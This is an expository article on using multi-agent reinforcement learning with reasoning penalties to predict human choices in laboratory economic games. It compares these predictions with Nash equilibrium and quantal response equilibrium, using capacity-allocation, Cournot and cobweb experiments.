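# Predicting human behaviour in economic games with multi-agent reinforcement learning

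## Background: games, equilibrium, and agents that learn by reinforcement

Behavioural game theory studies how people choose when the outcome depends on the choices of others as well as their own. Much of its evidence comes from laboratory games, where the task is to predict from the rules what share of subjects will choose each action. Economists have traditionally made these predictions with equilibrium theory, and they are often wrong. In *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Evans and Ganesh (2024) instead train many simulated agents together by trial and error. They penalise each agent to a different degree for reasoning, and adjust the penalties until the simulated choices resemble the human ones.

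### What a laboratory game measures

In a controlled economic experiment, subjects, usually students, read the rules of a game, make decisions, and receive money based on what they and the other players decided. Researchers set the payoffs, so they know what each subject could earn from each action, which they hardly ever know about real firms. Subjects may not care only about money, however. Most experiments run for many rounds and show subjects the result of each one, so subjects have time to learn.

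People facing identical payoffs choose differently, and the same person often changes their choice from one round to the next. Even the best forecast of a single action will therefore miss a good part of the data. A useful forecast is a distribution that gives the percentage of choices for each action. In *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, Erev and Roth (2007) report the proportion of subjects who chose a given action in successive blocks of a game lasting 200 rounds or slightly more. In some market experiments, the forecast is a distribution of the prices that result from the choices.

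### Payoffs, best responses and Nash equilibrium

A payoff is the number a player receives for a particular combination of everyone's actions. A strategy is a plan for choosing actions, and it may involve chance, as in "cooperate with probability 0.3". A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, that are all best responses to one another, so no player gains by changing only their own.

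The psychologists Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah ran a series of experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, and Erev and Roth reproduce one of their games. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | −10, 10 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 10, −10 | −1, −1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 earns 1 by cooperating and 10 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 earns −10 by cooperating and −1 by defecting. Defecting is the best response in both cases, and also when player 2 randomises. For example, against a player who cooperates half the time, cooperating earns −4.5 on average and defecting earns 4.5. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for player 2, and the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Each then earns −1, although each would earn 1 if both cooperated.

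In a single round, the equilibrium share of cooperators is zero. Rapoport and Chammah's subjects played 300 rounds against the same opponent without knowing how many rounds there would be. They cooperated about 30% of the time in the second block of fifty rounds and more than half the time in the last. This does not quite refute the theory, because 300 rounds with one partner amount to a single long game in which players can reward and punish each other, and long games of uncertain length can also have cooperative equilibria. An experiment by Danieli, which Erev and Roth describe, tested whether playing repeatedly with the same partner explained the cooperation. In the last fifty rounds, fixed pairs cooperated 65% of the time. When pairs were reshuffled within groups of four after every round, cooperation fell to 15%, much closer to the one-round equilibrium but still above it.

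### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to make better decisions through trial and error. In each state, the agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to another state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and is what game theorists call a strategy. For a simulated producer who must forecast next month's price, the state might be the recent prices, the action a forecast, and the reward a payment for accuracy. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards somewhat less.

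Behavioural economists used the phrase "reinforcement learning" earlier and in a different sense. According to *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), Bush and Mosteller proposed in 1955 that animals and people become more likely to repeat an action after it brings a good result. Erev and Roth work in the same tradition. In one of their models, each action has a "propensity" that moves 45% of the way toward the action's latest payoff after every round, and actions with higher propensities are more likely to be chosen. Models like this play about as many rounds as the human subjects did, whereas the newer methods let a neural network play as many simulated rounds as it needs to become good at the game.

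The network takes the state as input and produces one score for each action. A function called the softmax converts the scores f(a) into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(f(a)) / Σ_b exp(f(b))

An action with a higher score has a higher probability, and every action has a probability above zero. If two actions have scores of 1.39 and 0, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

Policy-gradient training changes the scores. The current policy plays a batch of rounds, and the algorithm estimates for each action taken an advantage, meaning how much better the result was than the agent could have expected in that state. It then adjusts the network's weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less. Trouble starts when the algorithm squeezes several adjustments out of the same batch, since the policy can then lurch a long way on thin evidence. Schulman,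 Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this in the algorithm now known as PPO. Let r be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( r·A , clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

where "clip" holds r within the stated limits and ε is typically 0.2. Once an action with a positive advantage has gone from a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, pushing it further adds nothing to the objective until the agent has collected fresh data. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, training with clipping averaged 0.82. Without it the average was −0.39, worse than not training at all.

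### Several learners at once

Nothing in PPO refers to other agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed, a learner in a game faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and training amounts to searching for a best response. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses this to connect game theory with reinforcement learning, describing a Nash equilibrium as a set of policies at which no agent's improvement step changes its policy.

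When all the agents learn together, each one's environment shifts under it. Matching pennies shows what can go wrong. Two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Start from two heads. The second player does better by switching to tails, whereupon the first switches to tails, the second goes back to heads, the first follows, and they are where they began. Learners that always take the currently best action go round this loop indefinitely, and a flat reward curve can make the loop look like convergence. The only equilibrium is for both to randomise evenly. (John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, provided players may randomise.)

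*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the same instability in larger economic simulations. In the AI Economist, a well-known model in which simulated citizens and a simulated tax planner both learn, the researchers had to let the citizens adapt to random taxes before the planner began to learn. No general theorem guarantees that agents trained together will reach an equilibrium, so Evans and Ganesh write that theirs "approximate" one. Researchers therefore have to check, for each training run, whether reward-maximising agents have reached the Nash equilibrium of a laboratory game.

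Garrido-Merchán also notes that the two fields use equilibrium differently. Game theorists treat it as a prediction in the sense of a consistent account of rational players, with no guarantee that anyone will reach it. Reinforcement-learning researchers treat it as a target for the algorithm. An algorithm reaching that target is not evidence of what students in a laboratory will do.

### Entropy and KL divergence

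To limit an agent's rationality one first needs a measure of how much a policy differs from what the agent would have done without thinking. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) ln π(a)

It is zero when one action has all the probability and largest when all actions are equally likely. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence measures how far one distribution π is from another, q:

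D(π‖q) = Σ_a π(a) ln( π(a) / q(a) )

Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma would toss a coin if it gave the choice no thought, so that q = (0.5, 0.5), and that after training it defects with probability 0.8. The divergence of its trained policy π from q is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. If the agent had learned to defect every time, the divergence would have been ln 2 = 0.693, the largest possible from this starting point. It would have been zero if the agent had been inclined to defect 80% of the time before training. Exchanging π and q in the original example gives 0.223, so the order of the arguments matters.

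When q is uniform over n actions, D(π‖q) equals ln n − H(π), here 0.693 − 0.500, so limiting divergence from q limits how far entropy can fall. With any other q, divergence no longer depends on entropy alone. For example, an agent whose q favours round numbers can keep favouring them without diverging from q.

Schulman and colleagues, who introduced PPO, also used KL divergence to measure how far the new policy had moved from the previous one. They tried penalising this divergence as an alternative to clipping, and the penalty's best score was 0.74. Evans and Ganesh measure divergence from the agent's prior, the action probabilities it would use if it did no reasoning, and use that divergence to represent the effort of thinking.

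### Agent-based models and hand-written rules

Economists simulated populations of decision-makers long before they began training them. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, describe agent-based modelling as a computational way of representing individual behaviour to study social phenomena. The modeller creates a population of software agents who differ from one another, gives them explicit rules, and lets them interact. A rule can be as general as seeking greater utility or as specific as cutting prices by 5% when inventory exceeds its target. The market's behaviour emerges from these interactions, not from solving equations for the market as a whole. Axtell and Farmer see a main advantage of the method in avoiding the "representative agent", the single average household or firm that stood in for everybody in much of twentieth-century economics.

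Many economists have avoided agent-based models. Leombruni and Richiardi (2005), in *Why are economists sceptical about agent-based simulations?*, asked why such models had not reached the leading journals and pointed to the difficulty of generalising from simulation runs and of estimating the models. Richiardi (2017), in *The Future of Agent-Based Modeling*, lists more complaints: the assumptions look arbitrary, the models have so many adjustable parts that no data could refute them, and their empirical grounding is often thin. Mainstream models constrain behaviour through rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs about the future coincide with the probabilities in the model. This assumption is demanding, but it leaves the modeller little room to invent behaviour.

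A further objection, which goes back to the economist Robert Lucas, is that people's best rules of behaviour depend on the environment, so a model with fixed rules will give misleading results when the environment changes. *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent-based model of the housing market whose builders had to redefine the agents' behaviour when regulation changed.

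Reinforcement learning looked like a remedy because the modeller specifies what agents want and can observe, and training produces the rule. In one case that Rawat reviews, 100 firms in a simulated economy followed a hand-coded trend-following rule until researchers replaced some of them with learners. The learners arrived at three distinct profit-making strategies, depending on how much competition they faced and how many other firms were learning. However, *EconAI* (2026) describes learning as moving the burden from expert judgement to data and computing power. That hardly matters for a laboratory game with two or three players, where a small network is enough. The more serious difficulty, and the starting point for Evans and Ganesh, is that an agent trained to maximise its reward tends toward perfect rationality, which economists had adopted agent-based models largely to avoid.

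One option is to treat the learning process itself as the model of human limitation. Rawat distinguishes a "solver" interpretation, in which the network is only a numerical tool for finding an equilibrium, from a "behavioural" one, in which it represents a person's cognition. On the behavioural interpretation, unfinished learning is informative. Kaplowitz, in a 2025 study that Rawat summarises, started simulated households at the fully rational solution and let them keep learning from experience. The households came to differ by about 0.20 in the share of a windfall they spent. Real unemployed households show a similar gap, with those who had few assets spending roughly 0.50 of a transfer and those who had many spending 0.34. Evans and Ganesh instead train their agents until learning levels off, but on a reward that includes a penalty for reasoning.

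### Training, calibration and testing

A claim of predictive success means little until it is clear whether the researcher means learning or fitting, because the two can use quite different data.

In training, the simulated agents play simulated rounds and PPO adjusts their networks to raise the simulated reward, without using data on human choices. In calibration, the modeller chooses the model's few free parameters so that its simulated choices match observed human choices. Evans and colleagues write calibration as a separate optimisation problem, in which an outer program tunes hidden parameters to reduce the gap between the simulator's output and real data. In testing, the modeller keeps the parameters fixed and measures the error on human data not used to choose them.

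Evans and Ganesh use cross-validation to separate calibration from testing. They split the human data in half, calibrate on one half and measure the error on the other, then swap the halves, and run the whole procedure five times. This guards against overfitting in models with adjustable costs. Nash equilibrium and standard multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which every agent simply maximises its reward, cannot overfit the human data because they have no free parameters.

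Predicting held-out choices from the same game is still a fairly easy test, because the parameters were fitted to choices made under the same payoffs. In a harder test, Erev and Roth took a two-parameter learning model, which Ert and Erev had estimated in a study of people making decisions alone, and used it to predict play in ten randomly selected games where one player's gain is the other's loss. They measured accuracy by the equivalent number of observations, which is roughly how many pairs of people one would have to watch playing a game before their average behaviour predicted the next pair better than the model does. The learning model scored 16.7 and equilibrium scored 1.17, so watching two pairs was enough to predict better than equilibrium.

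## Equilibrium as the predictor, tested in three market experiments

Equilibrium predicted behaviour poorly in the ten games that Erev and Roth used as a test. Economists still start from it, and anyone proposing a rival model has to address their reasons for doing so.

### The case for equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium follows from the payoffs alone. It has no free parameters that researchers could adjust to fit the data after a wrong prediction, so a correct prediction is evidence for the theory.

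Equilibrium also has the same definition in every game, whether the game is the prisoner's dilemma, retailers ordering stock or firms choosing how much to produce. In markets where people forecast prices, the counterpart is the rational-expectations equilibrium, the market outcome when everyone's price forecasts are right on average. An economist can therefore make a prediction for a market that no one has yet studied.

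The argument that probably persuades most economists is about learning. Subjects who play many rounds see what they earned, and those who notice a better action should switch to it. The switching stops only at a Nash equilibrium. *Learning in Cobweb Experiments* (Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2003) describes the same argument for forecasts: people who make systematic errors would learn from them and revise, so only a forecast without systematic errors can last. On this view, subjects can reach equilibrium through feedback and time, without solving equations. But learning need not reach equilibrium, as the loop in matching pennies shows.

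Evans and Ganesh tested their learning agents on three market experiments that suit this argument well. In each, subjects faced the same payoffs for 25 to 50 rounds.

### Ordering when supply is short

Chen, Su and Zhao (2012), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium*, studied two retailers who buy from one supplier. Thirty university students played 30 rounds, with a new random partner each time, so that no one could reward or punish a regular opponent. Each retailer had customers for 50 units, but the supplier had only 90. The retailers ordered at the same time, each choosing a whole number up to 100. If the orders came to more than 90, the supplier shared out the 90 units in proportion to them, so a retailer who ordered x against a rival's r received

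y = 90 · x / (x + r)

A retailer who received exactly 50 units earned 250 points. Each missing unit cost 5 points and each surplus unit cost 2.

A retailer's best order is the one that brings in exactly 50 units. Setting y to 50 gives 90x = 50x + 50r, so x = 1.25r. If the rival orders 40 or less, an honest order of 50 is enough. If both retailers start honestly at 50, each receives 45, and either can do better by ordering 63. The best reply to 63 is 79, the best reply to 79 is 99, and the best reply to 99 is the maximum of 100. Two orders cannot each be 1.25 times the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to order 100. Each then receives 45 units, the same as if both had ordered honestly.

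The most common orders in the experiment were between 60 and 80. Chen and colleagues concluded that equilibrium substantially overpredicts how much retailers inflate their orders. Subjects moved toward equilibrium with practice, but they might never have reached it however long they played.

The payoffs show two separate departures from equilibrium. The table gives a retailer's earnings, rounded to whole points, for several orders against two possible rivals.

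| Retailer's order | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival orders 70 | 208 | 225 | 240 | 249 | 244 |
| Rival orders 100 | 169 | 185 | 200 | 213 | 225 |

A typical order was 70. The best order against a rival who orders 70 is 88, so a subject with an accurate view of the other students had no reason to play the equilibrium order of 100. But on the whole subjects ordered too little even against the rivals they faced, and one who ordered 70 against 70 gave up 25 of a possible 250 points. A model that corrects only people's beliefs about each other will explain why they ordered less than 100, but not why they ordered less than 88.

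The prediction of 100 also depends heavily on the cap on orders. With a cap of 200, the equilibrium would have been 200. *An equilibrium analysis of linear proportional and uniform allocation* analyses this kind of sharing rule and finds that there may be no equilibrium, in which case a retailer can justify any order above what it wants. The size of the shortage, however, has no effect on the prediction. If the supplier had 99 units for the 100 that customers wanted, both retailers would still order 100 in equilibrium. I doubt that students would double their orders to make up for one missing unit, and in the model of limited reasoning in *Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games*, orders rise as capacity shrinks.

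*Decision Bias in Capacity Allocation Games with Uncertain Demand* (Chen and Zhao, 2015) reports a later experiment in which customers' demand was uncertain. The equilibrium also erred in the opposite direction, predicting more truthful orders than retailers placed. Because subjects' behaviour was less extreme than the equilibrium in both directions, a simple correction such as "people order less than theory predicts" would not have worked.

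### Choosing how much to produce

In a Cournot market, named after the French economist who analysed it in 1838, firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. The economist Lawrence Fouraker and the psychologist Sidney Siegel ran a well-known set of these experiments, which they published in 1963. The price was 2.4 − 0.04Q, where Q is the total output, and production cost nothing. A firm that produced q therefore earned, in cents,

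0.04 · q · (60 − Q)

If the other firms together produce R, the firm's profit is 0.04 · q · (60 − R − q), which is highest at q = (60 − R)/2. If all K firms produce the same amount, R is (K − 1)q, and solving for q gives q = 60/(K + 1). In equilibrium, each firm produces 20 when there are two firms and 15 when there are three.

Two other benchmarks help in reading the data. Firms acting together would maximise their joint profit, 0.04 · Q · (60 − Q), at a total output Q of 30. If total output reaches 60, the price falls to zero and no firm earns anything. The table gives output per firm, with each firm's profit per round in brackets.

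| | Joint-profit maximum | Nash equilibrium | Zero price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 15 (18 cents) | 20 (16 cents) | 30 (0 cents) |
| Three firms | 10 (12 cents) | 15 (9 cents) | 20 (0 cents) |

The joint-profit maximum is not an equilibrium because each firm could earn more by increasing its output alone. If one of two firms stays at 15, the other can raise its profit from 18 cents to just over 20 by producing 22, which cuts the first firm's profit to about 14.

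Whether learning would lead to the equilibrium depends on the number of firms. Suppose each firm chooses the best reply to what the others produced in the previous round. If two firms each start at 28, they move to 16, then 22, 19 and 20.5, and converge on 20. If three firms each start at 16, they alternate between 14 and 16 and never settle.

*Extended Optima and Equilibria for Continuous Games* (Gates and Westcott, 1981) describes a design in which subjects chose whole numbers from 8 to 32 and read their profits from a printed table. They stayed in the same pair or trio for 25 rounds, the first three of which were practice. Under "complete information" the table also showed competitors' profits, and under "incomplete information" it showed only the subject's own. Sixteen pairs and eleven trios played under each condition, for a total of 64 subjects in two-firm markets and 66 in three-firm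 markets.

When Evans and Ganesh combine the two information conditions, the equilibrium outputs, 20 and 15, are the most common choices in their respective games. But those choices make up at most a fifth of all decisions. Because the equilibrium prediction puts all the probability on one action, it is wrong about at least four decisions in five.

Combining the conditions hides a large difference between them. With incomplete information, Fouraker and Siegel found that the total output of 14 of the 16 pairs supported the equilibrium in round 24. Gates and Westcott do not find this surprising, since a subject who knows only their own profits has little to do except maximise them against the rival's last output, and for two firms that process leads to the equilibrium. With complete information the pattern disappeared. Holt (1982), in *An Experimental Test of the Consistent-Conjectures Hypothesis*,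 lists the total output of each of the 16 pairs in round 21:

25, 30, 30, 32, 33, 38, 39, 40, 40, 44, 45, 49, 50, 55, 59, 60

The median equals the equilibrium total of 40, but only two pairs had that total. The others ranged from full cooperation to a price of zero. Extra information about the rival's profits moved players further from equilibrium, perhaps because it let them think about cooperating or winning.

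With three firms and complete information, total output ranged from 40 to 70, with a median of 58, well above the equilibrium of 45. In three of the eleven trios it exceeded 60, so those subjects lost money in that round. Holt's explanation for why three-firm markets were so much more competitive is that no output guaranteed a profit, since a subject's two rivals could together produce 64. In a two-firm market the rival could produce at most 32, so a subject who produced 15 was sure of at least 7.5 cents, and few people would accept nothing when they could have that.

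Evans and Ganesh attribute the smaller peaks in the data, at 15 and 25 for two firms and at 20 for three, to a liking for round numbers, since they see nothing in expected reward that makes 15 attractive. But an output of 15 each maximises two firms' joint profit, and some pairs did reach a total of 30. For three firms, the price reaches zero when each produces 20. Only the peak at 25 matches none of the benchmarks, so it is the best evidence for round numbers. The experiment cannot separate the explanations at 15 and 20 because Fouraker and Siegel's parameters made those benchmarks round numbers too.

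The experimenters rounded the entries in the profit table, and Holt found that this created a second symmetric equilibrium in each game besides the one the formula gives. The second equilibrium is at 22 per firm for two firms and 16 for three. The change is small, but the modeller now has to choose between two equilibria, which weakens the claim that the theory gives a single answer without any judgement.

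Defenders of equilibrium can fairly reply that the scatter cost subjects little. A firm that produces d units more or less than its best reply loses only 0.04 · d² cents. If the rival produces 20, a subject who chooses 15 or 25 earns 15 cents instead of 16. Few people would work hard for one cent, even in 1960, so it would be odd to call this a serious failure of rationality. The reply is less convincing for the capacity game, where a subject who ordered 70 against 70 gave up a tenth of the possible earnings. Accepting this reply also means that payoffs alone are not enough to predict behaviour, because a prediction then needs some account of how people respond to small losses.

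Gates and Westcott tried to keep the logic of equilibrium and account for the scatter by predicting a region instead of a point. They looked for pairs of outputs at which each firm could "discipline" the other: if one firm made a small change that raised its own profit, the other could respond in a way that restored its own profit and left the first worse off than before the change. In the two-firm game, these pairs form two triangles that contain the equilibrium, the joint-profit maximum and the zero-price outcome. Over the 25 rounds with complete information, pairs outside the triangles occurred only 36% as often as they would have under random choice. However, the triangles cover 366 of the 625 possible pairs, so they give little idea of which pair the firms will choose, and Gates and Westcott themselves doubt that random choice is a plausible rival theory.

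### Forecasting a price that depends on the forecasts

Pig farmers have to decide how many pigs to raise before they know the sale price. If many of them expect a high price, they raise more pigs and the price falls. Economists call this the cobweb or hog-cycle model. Hommes and colleagues based an experiment on it at the University of Amsterdam, with 108 subjects, mostly undergraduates.

Each subject played an adviser to a producer of some unspecified good. The only task was to forecast the next period's price, a number between 0 and 10, for 50 periods. For a forecast f and an actual price p, the subject earned

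max(1300 − 260 · (p − f)², 0)

points, and 1300 points were worth one guilder, about 0.45 euros. An error of 1 cost 260 points, and an error of more than about 2.2 left nothing. Subjects saw past prices and their own past forecasts. They did not know the equations behind the price, how many others were in their market, or even that their forecasts affected it.

Each market had six subjects. A computer turned each forecast into a quantity supplied and found the price at which demand equalled supply:

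supply from each producer: S(f) = tanh(ψ · (f − 6)) + 1

demand: D(p) = 13.8 − 1.5p + a small random shock

price: p = (13.8 − total supply)/1.5 + noise

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so a producer supplies between 0 and 2 units. When the forecast is 6, the producer supplies 1 unit. The number ψ sets how sharply supply responds to the forecast. The noise had a variance of 0.25, and every market received the same sequence of shocks.

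In the rational-expectations equilibrium, everyone forecasts the price that their forecasts produce, apart from the noise. With ψ = 2 this price is 5.91. If all six subjects forecast 5.91, each producer supplies about 0.82 units, the total supply is about 4.93, and the price before noise is (13.8 − 4.93)/1.5 = 5.91. The price differs from 5.91 only by the noise, so its variance should be 0.25.

The experiment had three treatments that differed only in ψ, each with six markets and 36 subjects. ψ was 0.22 in the "stable" treatment, 0.5 in the "unstable" one and 2 in the "strongly unstable" one. The names describe what happens if everyone forecasts the last price. In the strongly unstable market without noise, if everyone forecasts 6, the price is 5.2. If everyone then forecasts 5.2, producers supply very little and the price jumps to 8.9. The next two prices are 1.2 and 9.2, and the market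 keeps swinging between them. In the stable treatment, each swing is smaller than the last, and the price settles at the equilibrium.

Expecting the last price to repeat is a crude forecasting rule, and slightly better rules remove the price swings. When Hommes and colleagues simulated producers who forecast the average of all past prices, the price settled near the equilibrium after about ten periods, even in the strongly unstable market. The prediction from the learning argument was therefore that the price would converge in all three treatments.

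The table sets the prediction beside the prices in the experiment. Each range covers the six markets in a treatment.

| | Stable | Unstable | Strongly unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium price | 5.57 | 5.73 | 5.91 |
| Average price, all 50 periods | 5.60–5.69 | 5.76–5.95 | 5.78–6.07 |
| Equilibrium variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance, all 50 periods | 0.31–0.41 | 0.46–0.80 | 1.56–4.23 |
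| Variance, last 25 periods | 0.29–0.32 | 0.26–0.60 | 0.66–3.32 |

Equilibrium predicted the average price to within 0.22 in every market, which is impressive given that the subjects never saw the equations behind it. In the stable treatment the variance was also close to the prediction, and over the last 25 periods it was not significantly different from the predicted 0.25 in any of the six markets. In the strongly unstable treatment the variance averaged about 2.6 over the whole experiment, more than ten times the prediction. It fell with time, but in the last 25 periods it was still significantly too high in all six strongly unstable markets, as it was in five of the six markets in the unstable treatment.

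Economists call this excess volatility, meaning that prices move more than changes in the underlying conditions can explain. Robert Shiller argued in 1981 that stock prices behave this way, but nobody knows exactly how much movement the underlying conditions would justify for real shares. In the laboratory, the experimenters set the noise themselves, so they could measure the excess directly.

Hommes and colleagues found almost no regular patterns in prices, even in the unstable treatments, so subjects were not missing an obvious chance to earn more by predicting price swings. This is also consistent with rational-expectations theory. Subjects still earned less than the roughly 61,000 points each would have earned at the equilibrium. They averaged about 55,000 in the stable treatment and 30,000 in the strongly unstable one. Six producers who each moved their forecast a fifth of the way toward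 the latest price would have earned about 38,000 in the strongly unstable market, although that rule leaves regular swings in the price.

Hommes and colleagues attribute the volatility to differences between people's beliefs, and the equations show why these differences matter more in some markets. Suppose five subjects forecast the equilibrium price and the sixth forecasts 0.2 too high. In the stable treatment this lowers the price by about 0.03, too little to notice among the shocks. In the strongly unstable treatment it lowers the price by about 0.26, half the standard deviation of the noise. Some of the other five respond to the low price by revising their forecasts, which moves the price again. None of the simple learning rules in the study reproduces this volatility. Forecasting the last price gives swings that are too large and too regular, while averaging past prices makes the swings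 die out too quickly.

Evans and Ganesh use only the strongly unstable treatment, with 36 of the 108 subjects. This is reasonable because that treatment has volatility to explain, but it means they test equilibrium on the cobweb data it fits worst. In the stable markets, an error-free forecaster already models the price well, so a more elaborate one would have little room to improve.

### Where equilibrium predicts well

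Hommes and colleagues noticed that rational expectations described prices well in the treatment where just forecasting the last price would have converged. This suggests a rough way to judge, before running an experiment, whether the equilibrium will predict behaviour, by working out whether a naive player who replies to the previous round would end up there. The Cournot results partly agree. With two firms, the naive process converges, and the median total output was at the equilibrium even under complete information. With three firms, the process oscillates forever, and the median total output was well above the equilibrium.

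The capacity game does not fit. Naive replies starting from honest orders reach 100 in four steps. Subjects had 30 rounds and moved towards 100, but mostly stayed between 60 and 80.

The number of competitors also matters. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier Cournot experiments and ran new ones with two to five firms under otherwise identical conditions. They found some collusion with two firms and outputs near the equilibrium with three. With four or five firms they found no collusion, and output was typically at or above the equilibrium level. The equilibrium predicted their three-firm results better than it predicted those of Fouraker and Siegel's trios, so the naive-player test cannot be a complete explanation either.

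Equilibrium predicts behaviour best when players understand the payoffs, have some experience, and cannot build a relationship with one opponent. Holt ran a two-firm market in which the equilibrium was for each firm to produce 8 units, joint profit was highest at 6 each, and at 12 each the price only covered average cost. Twelve subjects with experience of similar games played ten rounds, with a different partner in each. Their first choices were scattered. By the seventh round two-thirds of them chose 9, and in the last round seven of the twelve chose 8. When Holt kept subjects in the same pairs and ended the market at random, some pairs settled on 6 instead.

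Against a rival producing 8, choosing 9 instead of 8 lowered a subject's earnings from 77 cents to 76 and the rival's from 77 to 73. One subject wrote that the penny was worth losing because it kept the other firm's profits down. For someone who feels that way, 9 may be a rational choice, and the equilibrium prediction is wrong only because it assumes that subjects care only about their own money.

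In all three market experiments, subjects had reason to adjust when others' expectations or outputs rose, but only in the cobweb and Cournot markets did they have reason to move the opposite way. Hommes and colleagues suggest that this difference matters for the average as well as the variance. When producers expect a high price they supply more, which lowers the price and corrects their mistaken belief. In a market for shares, buyers who expect a high price push it up, which appears to confirm their belief. Hommes and colleagues cite an experiment van de Velden published in 2001, in which subjects in such a market found it much harder to learn the correct price and bubbles seemed more likely. The accurate averages in the cobweb experiment therefore give little reason to expect equilibrium to predict average prices well in financial markets.

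## Equilibrium with errors and limited reasoning

A subject in the two-firm Cournot market who missed the best reply by five units lost one cent. Nash equilibrium gives that choice a probability of zero, the same as a choice that loses everything. Many behavioural economists think equilibrium theory can be corrected by adding just one or two easily interpreted parameters. One describes how strongly the cost of a mistake deters people from making it, and the other describes how many steps ahead they reason about their opponents.

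### Errors that become rarer as they cost more

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the first idea to the psychologists Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce. Their subjects compared two lights or two sounds, and their answers were partly random when the two were nearly equal. Economists replaced brightness with expected payoff. A player who chooses better actions more often, but not always, is making a quantal response. The usual formula for it is the logit:

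π(a) = exp(U(a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(U(b)/λ)

Here U(a) is the expected payoff of action a, and λ is the processing cost. This is the softmax function again, with payoffs divided by λ in place of a network's scores. Most papers on the subject instead use 1/λ, the player's precision.

Suppose two actions pay 10 and 8. The player chooses the better one with probability 0.98 at λ = 0.5, 0.73 at λ = 2, and 0.52 at λ = 20, which is close to chance. Only the difference between the payoffs matters, so payoffs of 110 and 108 give the same probabilities. Multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. λ is therefore in the same units as the payoffs, such as money or points, and a value estimated in cents needs converting before it is used for a game in dollars.

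The logit formula can also describe a player who makes no mistakes. A player may have small private reasons for liking one action more than another. If these reasons act like independent draws from an extreme value distribution, added to the payoffs, then a player who always chooses the action with the highest total follows the formula exactly. Evans and Ganesh use a third interpretation, in which the player maximises expected payoff minus λ times the KL divergence from a uniform prior.

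A player's expected payoffs in a game depend on the choices of the other players, who also make errors. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, every player makes a quantal response to the others' actual choice probabilities. The equilibrium is a fixed point because, if players expect these probabilities, their responses reproduce them.

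A simplified capacity game shows how to find a QRE. Each retailer orders either 70 or 100. Ordering 100 earns 19 points more than ordering 70 if the rival orders 70, and 40 points more if the rival orders 100. λ is 40 points. If each retailer expects the other to order 100 half the time, ordering 100 earns 29.5 points more on average, and the formula gives it a probability of 0.68. This doesn't match the expected one half, so we repeat the calculation with 0.68, which gives 0.70. Starting from 0.70 gives 0.70 again, so that is the QRE. If the rival never made errors, it would always order 100, and the retailer would then order 100 with probability 0.73.

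Under QRE, the argument about small losses gives a prediction for the distribution of outputs in the Cournot market. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the best reply, so the logit formula produces a bell curve around it. At λ = 2 cents, the curve's standard deviation is about 5 units. With two firms, the curve is centred on the equilibrium output of 20. With three firms, the minimum output of 8 cuts off part of the lower side, which raises average output to about 15.5, slightly above the equilibrium of 15. Fouraker and Siegel's trios also produced more than the equilibrium, but their median under complete information was about 19 per firm. No value of λ gives the separate peaks at 15 and 25 in the two-firm data, because a bell curve has only one peak.

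QRE has predicted some clear patterns that Nash equilibrium misses. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number, both receive the lower of the two, and whoever named it gets a bonus. The Nash prediction doesn't depend on the size of the bonus, but in experiments people name lower numbers when the bonus is larger. QRE predicts this because a larger bonus makes it more costly to name the higher number, which gives the opponent a reason to go lower too. Camerer, Ho and Chong, who developed a rival model, wrote in 2004 that QRE "should replace Nash as the static benchmark". Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, quote this and prove that QRE can match any behaviour in a single game unless the modeller restricts the errors.

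The logit formula is one such restriction, but the choice of formula can change the direction of a predicted effect. *The impact of the number of sellers on quantal response equilibrium predictions* examines markets in which sellers compete by posting prices. Adding sellers lowers the average price in a QRE built on a power function but can raise it in a logit QRE.

### QRE in the capacity game

Chen and colleagues fitted a QRE to their students' orders by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values that make the observed orders most probable. The QRE explained the data better than the alternative behavioural theories they tried. The students moved toward equilibrium with practice, which corresponds to a falling λ in the QRE.

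QRE suits this game because the equilibrium order of 100 is also the largest order allowed, so retailers can only err by ordering too little. A retailer who expects such errors needs a smaller order to secure 50 units.

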